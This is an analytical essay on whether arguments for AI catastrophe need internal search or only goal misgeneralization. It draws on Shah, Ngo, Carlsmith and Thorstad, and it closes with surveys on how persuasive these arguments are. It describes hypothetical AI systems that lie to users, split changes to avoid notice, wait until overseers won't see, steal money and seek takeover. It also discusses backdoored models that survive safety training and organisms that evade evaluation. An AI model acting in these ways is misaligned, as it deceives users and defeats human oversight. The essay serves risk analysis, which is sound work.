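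Shah and colleagues start from two imagined AI systems that are both very knowledgeable and intelligent. One does what its designers intended. The other has an unwanted goal, but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so training could produce either. If it produces the deceptive system, that system will look for ways to get around human oversight.

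This system seems to need an internal goal, although Shah and colleagues' definition does not require one. Even if it meets Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment, it still has to plan, because it must work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. The example also does not show how likely training is to produce the deceptive system, since training may find one of the two systems much more easily than the other.

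In the story of the coding system, the system can write useful code and learn about itself from the internet without planning. It needs to plan when it uses this knowledge to devise a new way of getting clicks. Waiting until it is confident that its overseers won't notice also requires planning, because it has to predict what they would see and do. So does stealing money, which only helps with the goal if the system later uses the money to bribe people. In a more ambitious ending, the system waits until it has developed technology that would let it take over the world, which requires planning over an even longer period.

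None of these plans has to be hidden inside the network. The version of the system that reasons in writing could carry out the same plot, but its overseers might read the plan first unless it left out the important steps. The version that acts from habit would not carry out the whole plot. It might learn to split a doubtful change into small, harmless-looking pieces if that had earned clicks in training, but it would not steal money to buy more clicks.

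In Shah and colleagues' other story, an AI arranges Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she usually met friends in restaurants, so the AI learned to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever she preferred. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call because she doesn't want to get sick. The AI tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and she agrees to go to the restaurant.

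Booking the restaurant could be a habit. The lie looks more like planning, because it answers Alice's specific objection and advances the AI's goal. But a language model that had read a lot of sales talk might also produce a reassuring falsehood out of habit. *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects on beliefs and behaviour, without requiring intent, so the lie could count as deception whether it came from planning or habit. However, the survey also lists planning as one of the capabilities a system needs to deceive.

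Selection can also produce evasion without planning. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) evolved to recognize when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resume it afterwards. None of the organisms needed to understand the test, since those that happened to behave well during it were more likely to survive.

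This kind of evasion has to develop over many rounds of testing. A system that is trained and then released does not go through those rounds, because its behaviour after release no longer affects its training. A bad habit can still survive correction if training does not bring it out. Ngo and colleagues report that Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well when the date suggested training and badly when it suggested deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived further safety training. The researchers taught this behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that it would arise by accident.

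### Arguments that keep planning

Ngo and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as one way for a system to acquire a misaligned goal, but the rest of their argument depends on the system planning towards that goal. It also requires the goal to be broad in scope, because an agent that plans only for its immediate reward has no reason to hide its misaligned goal until training is over.

They give several reasons to expect broad goals. Developers may train systems directly on long tasks, such as running an organization. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent, which would make "follow instructions" easier to learn than "follow instructions up to a certain time". And people often broaden their own goals. Humans evolved to want the approval of those around them, but many now seek it from millions of strangers. None of these reasons depends on what form the planning takes.

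Joe Carlsmith's argument explicitly requires planning. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people would achieve. In Thorstad's summary, Carlsmith argues that such systems will become possible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He also argues that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, and that this will eventually lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

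Carlsmith's argument can rely on planning done in text or in surrounding software, so it does not require internal search as Hubinger and colleagues define it. But it requires more than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in a few tests. The table compares the three kinds of system.

| Step | Internal search | Planning in another form | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence in new situations | Likely, if the system's model of the world still applies | Likely, on the same condition | Only where practised responses still work |
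| Seeking power | Plausible, if the goal is broad and other goals don't restrain it | Plausible, on the same conditions | Only in ways similar to those that training rewarded |
| Avoiding correction | Plausible, if the system understands how people oversee it | Plausible, but people may be able to read the plan | Only through habits that training or testing happened to select |

### How wrong the goal would have to be

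A system could plan, seek some power and still be no threat to humanity, because most goals are not worth a catastrophe. Thorstad describes two ways a goal could be wrong enough to lead to one. The system might care far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

Thorstad accepts that goals will misgeneralize to some degree, but doubts that they will go this wrong. Training on a wider range of situations should reduce the number of mistakes a system can make. The known examples often come from very simple agents, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone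 tumours to speed up its research, it refused on moral grounds.

Ngo and colleagues had already responded to a similar argument. A capable system does not choose its own goals, even if it understands what its developers want. Training selects goals that score well and that its inductive biases favour, and these are not necessarily the goals the developers intended. A model's answers are also a poor guide to its behaviour. Language models have kept cheating at coding tasks even when instructed that cheating was completely unacceptable.

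A system's other goals might still restrain it, just as Thorstad's other goals keep him from robbing banks. Ngo and colleagues agree that a system might learn good goals along with bad ones, and that with luck the good ones would prevent serious harm. But they worry that the system could find loopholes in its good goals. Suppose a system wants to make money and to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, so that one strategy in a thousand is honest by its standard but dishonest by ours. If strategies are independent, a system that considers ten of them has about a 1% chance of finding a loophole, while one that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one.

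The worry about loopholes therefore depends heavily on planning and gets worse as planning improves, but it does not show that a loophole would be catastrophic. Thorstad is right that no known case of goal misgeneralization involves a goal worth disempowering humanity for. But agents in mazes and video games had no opportunity to disempower anyone, so they are weak evidence about how extreme the goals of much more capable systems will be.

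A habitual system does not compare the value of clicks with the value of human freedom, so its harm cannot come from getting that comparison wrong. The harm depends mainly on how many people use the system and what they let it control.

### Harm without planning

A single model can serve millions of people, and every copy has the same tendencies. One person who insists on eating out during a pandemic may make a few people sick, but a scheduling system that keeps booking restaurant meals for millions of users could noticeably speed up the spread of the disease, even without deceiving anyone.

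In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a very large number of AI systems that think very fast. People now often need to understand a system quite well before they can deploy it, but AI may take over that work too. When an audience member objected, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into deploying each one.

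Failures could also set off other failures. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. For example, there may be no pandemic or major war, and clean water may be cheap in rich countries. If one of these things changes, a few AI systems may fail. Their failures change the world further, so other systems face conditions they weren't trained in and may fail too.

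Suppose the systems that order stock for shops have learned to double an order whenever a delivery fails to arrive. This works well when one supplier has a problem, but in a general shortage all the shops double their orders at once and make the shortage worse. Systems that set prices or plan deliveries then also face conditions they have never encountered. Each system is competently doing what it learned to do, and none is seeking power.

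A chain of failures like this could do great harm, but it would not be the catastrophe that the four steps describe, because the systems would not try to stop people from correcting them. People could switch the systems off and retrain them if they noticed the problem in time and did not depend too heavily on the systems to do so.

One commenter in the discussion of Christiano's point suggested automating this safeguard. For example, suppose a factory robot opens an emergency exit while looking for a part it dropped. A monitor that has learned to summarize factory scenes would fail to summarize the daylight and open sky, because they look nothing like the factory, and would then bring the robot to a safe stop. Another commenter replied that a change can matter without looking strange. If the factory installs a new machine with its own AI, the monitor may treat it as ordinary equipment, even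 though the robot has never worked alongside another AI. A safe stop also cannot undo permanent damage, such as the loss of the last tree in Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping game.

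## What the weaker premise gains and loses in persuasiveness

Dropping the assumption of internal search makes the premise of the 2019 argument easier to accept, but it also gives readers more reason to doubt that catastrophe follows from it.

### A likelier premise and a weaker inference

Let G mean that a system competently pursues a wrong goal, S that it uses internal search, and C that a catastrophe happens. A system with a wrong goal either searches or doesn't, so the probability of a catastrophe involving a wrong goal is the sum of two cases:

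P(C and G) = P(G) × P(S given G) × P(C given G and S) + P(G) × P(no S given G) × P(C given G without S)

Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that P(G) is 0.5, P(S given G) is 0.4, P(C given G and S) is 0.2, and P(C given G without S) is 0.02. The case with search then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the case without search contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.006.

| | Premise: wrong goal and internal search | Premise: wrong goal |
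|---|---|---|
| Probability of the premise | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe if the premise is true | 0.2 | 0.092 |
| Risk the argument covers | 0.04 | 0.046 |

Dropping the assumption of internal search cannot lower the risk covered, whatever the numbers. The broader argument still covers every system that searches and has a wrong goal, so it includes the whole 0.04. Systems that have a wrong goal but don't search add to that total unless they are harmless. The additional 0.006 is risk that already existed but that the narrower argument did not cover.

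The broader argument may still feel weaker. Accepting the new premise implies about a 9% chance of catastrophe, down from 20% under the original, because most of the added cases are harmless. A machine that secretly weighs up plans is also easier to imagine as a threat than one with unspecified insides. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

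How much the change helps depends on what the reader already thinks about search. The next table varies only P(S given G) and keeps the other illustrative numbers the same.

| P(S given G) | Risk covered if the argument assumes search | Risk covered if it doesn't | Chance of catastrophe given a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0145 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.182 |

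For a reader who thinks search very unlikely, dropping the assumption of internal search almost triples the risk the argument covers, but a wrong goal then leads to catastrophe less than 3% of the time. The argument covers almost no additional risk for a reader who already expects search. The weaker premise therefore added more to the argument in 2019 than it does today, because researchers have since found evidence of learned search.

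### What becomes easier to defend

Researchers can demonstrate goal misgeneralization by training an agent to play a game, moving a coin and filming what happens. Viewers can see that the agent is good at the game but doing the wrong thing, even if they know no theory of optimization. The 2019 premise is harder to demonstrate, because researchers would have to find a search inside a network and work out what it is searching for.

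This has made the coin a convenient example for official reports. In a box on how misalignment can arise, *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the agent that ignored the coin to illustrate how a model may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data. Neither this passage nor the glossary entry on goal misgeneralisation in the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentions internal search. The glossary defines the term as correctly following an objective in training but applying it in unintended ways elsewhere.

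Both passages simplify. The glossary makes it sound as if the system learned the right objective and then misapplied it. In the 2026 box, the agent goes to the coin's original location, but Langosco and colleagues found that it ran past that point when it could get through the wall. These details hardly matter to a policymaker who only needs to know that a correct reward does not guarantee the right behaviour. The 2026 report also does not rest the case for catastrophe on the coin example. It lists planning separately, among the capabilities needed for a loss of control, and defines those capabilities by a system's observable behaviour.

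*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the weaker premise a larger role. It presents goal misgeneralization as a way people could lose control of AI even if they specify their goals perfectly, because an AI could behave as intended throughout training and safety testing and stop doing so only once it is in use. But the paper is about powerful AI agents that devise plans, so it brings back much of the assumption of internal search that the definition of goal misgeneralization leaves out.

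The weaker premise can also be stated in the ordinary vocabulary of machine learning. Langosco and colleagues took the term from Rohin Shah, and explain in a footnote that they wanted to emphasize the connection to research on generalization and to "not depend on a notion of optimization". Most machine learning researchers already accept that many patterns can fit the training data equally well, and that a network may learn one that fails elsewhere. The only further step is to accept that the pattern might be a goal. One former sceptic recalled in an online discussion that they had been unpersuaded by stories about dangerous AI because these rarely used concepts from machine learning. The sceptic did not disagree with the abstract arguments, but suspected that the size of the problem depended on how machine learning worked in practice.

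Finally, the weaker premise would still hold if researchers discovered that trained networks are only collections of heuristics. In the illustrative example, P(S given G) would fall to zero, and the 2019 argument would cover no risk. The broader argument would still cover 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. That is a quarter of what the 2019 argument covered before the discovery, but the broader argument does not depend on how the dispute about networks' internals is resolved.

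### The charge of renaming shortcut learning

Machine learning researchers already had several names for relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. They call it shortcut learning, and also speak of spurious correlations or of Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The program that detected wolves by the snow in the photographs is an example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of this research, notes that people generally use such terms informally, and that most earlier surveys covered only one of the terms or one area, such as medical images. A sceptic might reasonably ask whether "goal misgeneralization" is just another loose term.

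CoinRun fits the older description. The 2024 survey argues that a correlation can be spurious even if it is perfect in the training data, as it was in CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance. They describe both problems as competent misgeneralization that works in training and fails elsewhere, and they cite research on shortcuts to explain why an agent would learn an easy proxy.

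The resemblance to shortcut learning also helps the argument. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak but described the underlying problem of distribution shift as very widely documented. If goal misgeneralization is just shortcut learning in agents, then decades of classifiers failing under distribution shift are evidence that networks are prone to it. A critic who dismisses goal misgeneralization as a familiar problem therefore can't easily object that it has rarely been observed.

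The term "goal misgeneralization" is still useful because greater knowledge corrects some learned shortcuts but makes a system with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. Suppose a warehouse robot should fetch fragile parcels, which were always in red boxes during training. If the robot has learned that red boxes contain fragile things, it will start fetching the right parcels when it finds out that they don't. If it has instead learned to fetch red boxes for their own sake, the same discovery won't change its behavior, and a better map of the warehouse will only help it collect more red boxes.

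Ngo and colleagues rely on the same difference in their warning about better predictions. They find agents that predict and evaluate separately useful for intuition, but want the concept to also cover agents without a learned model of the world. The reply to the renaming charge is less convincing for those agents. In a robot that acts from habit, "red means fragile" and "fetch red boxes" may be the same rule, in which case nobody can say whether the robot has a false belief or a wrong goal. The best reply therefore depends on planning, or at least on some separation between what a system knows and what it pursues.

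Someone who drops the assumption of internal search can still defend goal misgeneralization as a separate term by pointing to its consequences. Shah and colleagues' agent followed a bad guide and did worse than if it had stood still. This justifies the term for agents, because their skills can produce worse results than incompetence would. It does little to justify the term for image classifiers, where "shortcut" already describes the problem well.

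### Small examples and simple remedies

Hadshar found that every known example came from a demonstration rather than a system in use, and that none had caused harm in the real world. Some demonstrations involved very crude differences between training and testing. Hadshar also doubted that developers would deploy a system with a badly wrong goal, since this would often spoil its performance. For example, a program that has learned to look for rulers in photographs of skin will soon turn out to be bad at finding tumours.

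Victoria Krakovna, who worked on the 2022 paper with Shah, said in an interview for the review that "goal misgeneralization" was perhaps more of a shorthand, because the system might only be following the wrong heuristic. This narrows the claim, but the weaker premise may require only behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hadshar also allows that if a capable enough system behaves this way, it is functionally misaligned whatever it represents inside.

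More recently, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the evidence. It covered 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered all of it, and had results that would carry over to real use. Goal misgeneralization was rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Five other properties received the same label, but the rating for goal misgeneralization rested on one assessment, compared with seven for strategic deception. The raters thought that the behaviour in that one study might be random or inconsistent, and that the definition of goal misgeneralization combined several kinds of failure.

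This result is awkward for a premise whose main attraction is that researchers can demonstrate it. The selection of studies partly explains it. Uuk and colleagues favoured influential work that tested several models and discussed loss of control, did not assess the game experiments, and covered only systems available up to mid-2025. But the result still suggests that the clean demonstrations are in small games, while the evidence from language models, which matter more, is harder to interpret.

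The advantage of a small game is that everyone knows what the reward was and can see what the agent did instead. Jacob Hilton, another researcher interviewed for Hadshar's review, thought the lack of dramatic examples was to be expected. An AI that decided to take over the world to fetch a coffee would be making its mistake at a very high level of abstraction, and no AI in 2023 could reason at that level. This was a fair explanation at the time, but it is less satisfying after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, even if the agents' goal there remains unclear.

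Critics can also point out that more varied training often reduces or removes the problem, as it did in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. In *CoinRun* (2023), the company Aligned AI presents an agent that extends an underdefined goal correctly to new levels, and concludes that the problem of goal generalization is solvable. A simplified game in which everybody already knew the intended goal and the likely mistake is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

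The best reply is that only the right kind of variety helps. The original CoinRun agents trained on a huge number of different levels and learned to get through unfamiliar ones, but they did not learn that the coin mattered. Langosco and colleagues note that without such variety, an agent tends to memorize moves and fail in a new place. More variety of the wrong kind could therefore make an agent more skilled without making its goal any clearer.

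Once developers know which features to separate, they can add the right variety to training, for example by moving a coin. But they cannot safely give a very capable system thousands of real opportunities to escape their control. Thorstad expects broader training to narrow the range of mistakes, which is reasonable for ordinary situations but less reassuring for rare ones that developers haven't thought of or can't reproduce.

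### Separate support for the later steps

The weaker premise loses persuasiveness mainly because most of the argument's later steps require planning, and having a wrong goal does not guarantee that a system plans. Adding any form of planning to the premise can restore much of the original argument's persuasiveness.

The 0.02 in the illustrative example averages over very different systems. Suppose instead that half of the systems without internal search plan in written reasoning and are just as dangerous as those that search, while the other half act from habit and never cause a catastrophe. The average for systems without search is then 0.1. The premise "a wrong goal and planning in any form" has probability 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.35. The chance of catastrophe given that premise is 0.2, as in the 2019 argument, so the risk covered is 0.07 instead of 0.04.

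This version of the argument is somewhat less general than goal misgeneralization, but the inference is just as strong. The coin example can still illustrate how a wrong goal arises, but the evidence for planning has to come from systems that demonstrably plan. The numbers are based on the assumption that written planning is as dangerous as hidden search, which is probably too pessimistic if people read the plans.

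### What surveys show about persuasion

The following surveys and interviews offer only indirect evidence about whether the argument from internal search or the argument from goal misgeneralization would persuade more people, because none of them compares the two.

The nearest comparison is with two arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2024, but the match is poor. The first, about competent agents whose goals conflict with human welfare, is the closer of the two to the 2019 argument, but it doesn't require internal search. The second, called "powerful black boxes", holds that people don't understand the mechanisms of trained systems, and that systems nobody understands are more likely to have undesired consequences. Like goal misgeneralization, it assumes nothing about what happens inside those systems, but it doesn't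 mention a wrong goal.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how members of the American public reacted to these arguments. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated it from 1 to 5 and gave a new estimate. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control were the best at raising estimates, the arguments about new agents were in the middle, and the black-box argument was among the worst.

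This ranking is weak evidence. Every argument had an average rating between 2 and 3, and the third most compelling was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Presentation also mattered. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, even though many called the argument fairly compelling.

Experts are also hard to persuade with a short text. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those contacted. Field randomly assigned each of them one of four readings, including a piece on alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that any reading had an effect.

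Field's respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that might escape control, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives. Removing internal search from the argument may not help much with this group, since "goal misgeneralization" still contains the word "goal". A description of the coin experiment that left the word out might persuade more of them. Unfamiliarity is another obstacle, because 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Those who knew it well were less likely to see future AI as a mere tool, but this doesn't show that learning about it changed their minds, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

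There is somewhat better evidence that machine learning researchers like technical material and concrete examples. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 of them several introductions to AI safety. They tended to prefer pieces by other machine learning researchers, and several criticized philosophical approaches and asked for empirical evidence. A talk by Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI was the least popular. These preferences seem to favour an argument supported by an experiment, but a commenter pointed out that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. The favourite, a series by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, spent little time on AI risk.

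Longer conversations may be more persuasive. In early 2022, an interviewer discussed the risks of advanced AI with 97 AI researchers, who disagreed about whether the argument from misalignment was valid. Some of those with no interest in working on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in current systems. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. An example such as the coin would at least give such a conversation a concrete starting point.

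People who are already worried seem to need examples least. Several of the six researchers interviewed for Hadshar's review, none of them sceptics, said experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern. One attributed 60% of their concern to conceptual arguments and 40% to empirical examples, but admitted that these figures were a guess.

Thorstad reports that opponents "have tended to remain unconvinced" by informal arguments from misalignment, including those that cite goal misgeneralization. He thinks this is why some researchers turned to theorems about power. He is an opponent himself and did not survey others. He already accepts the weaker premise that goals misgeneralize to some degree, so more examples of it, such as agents running past coins, would give him no reason to change his mind.
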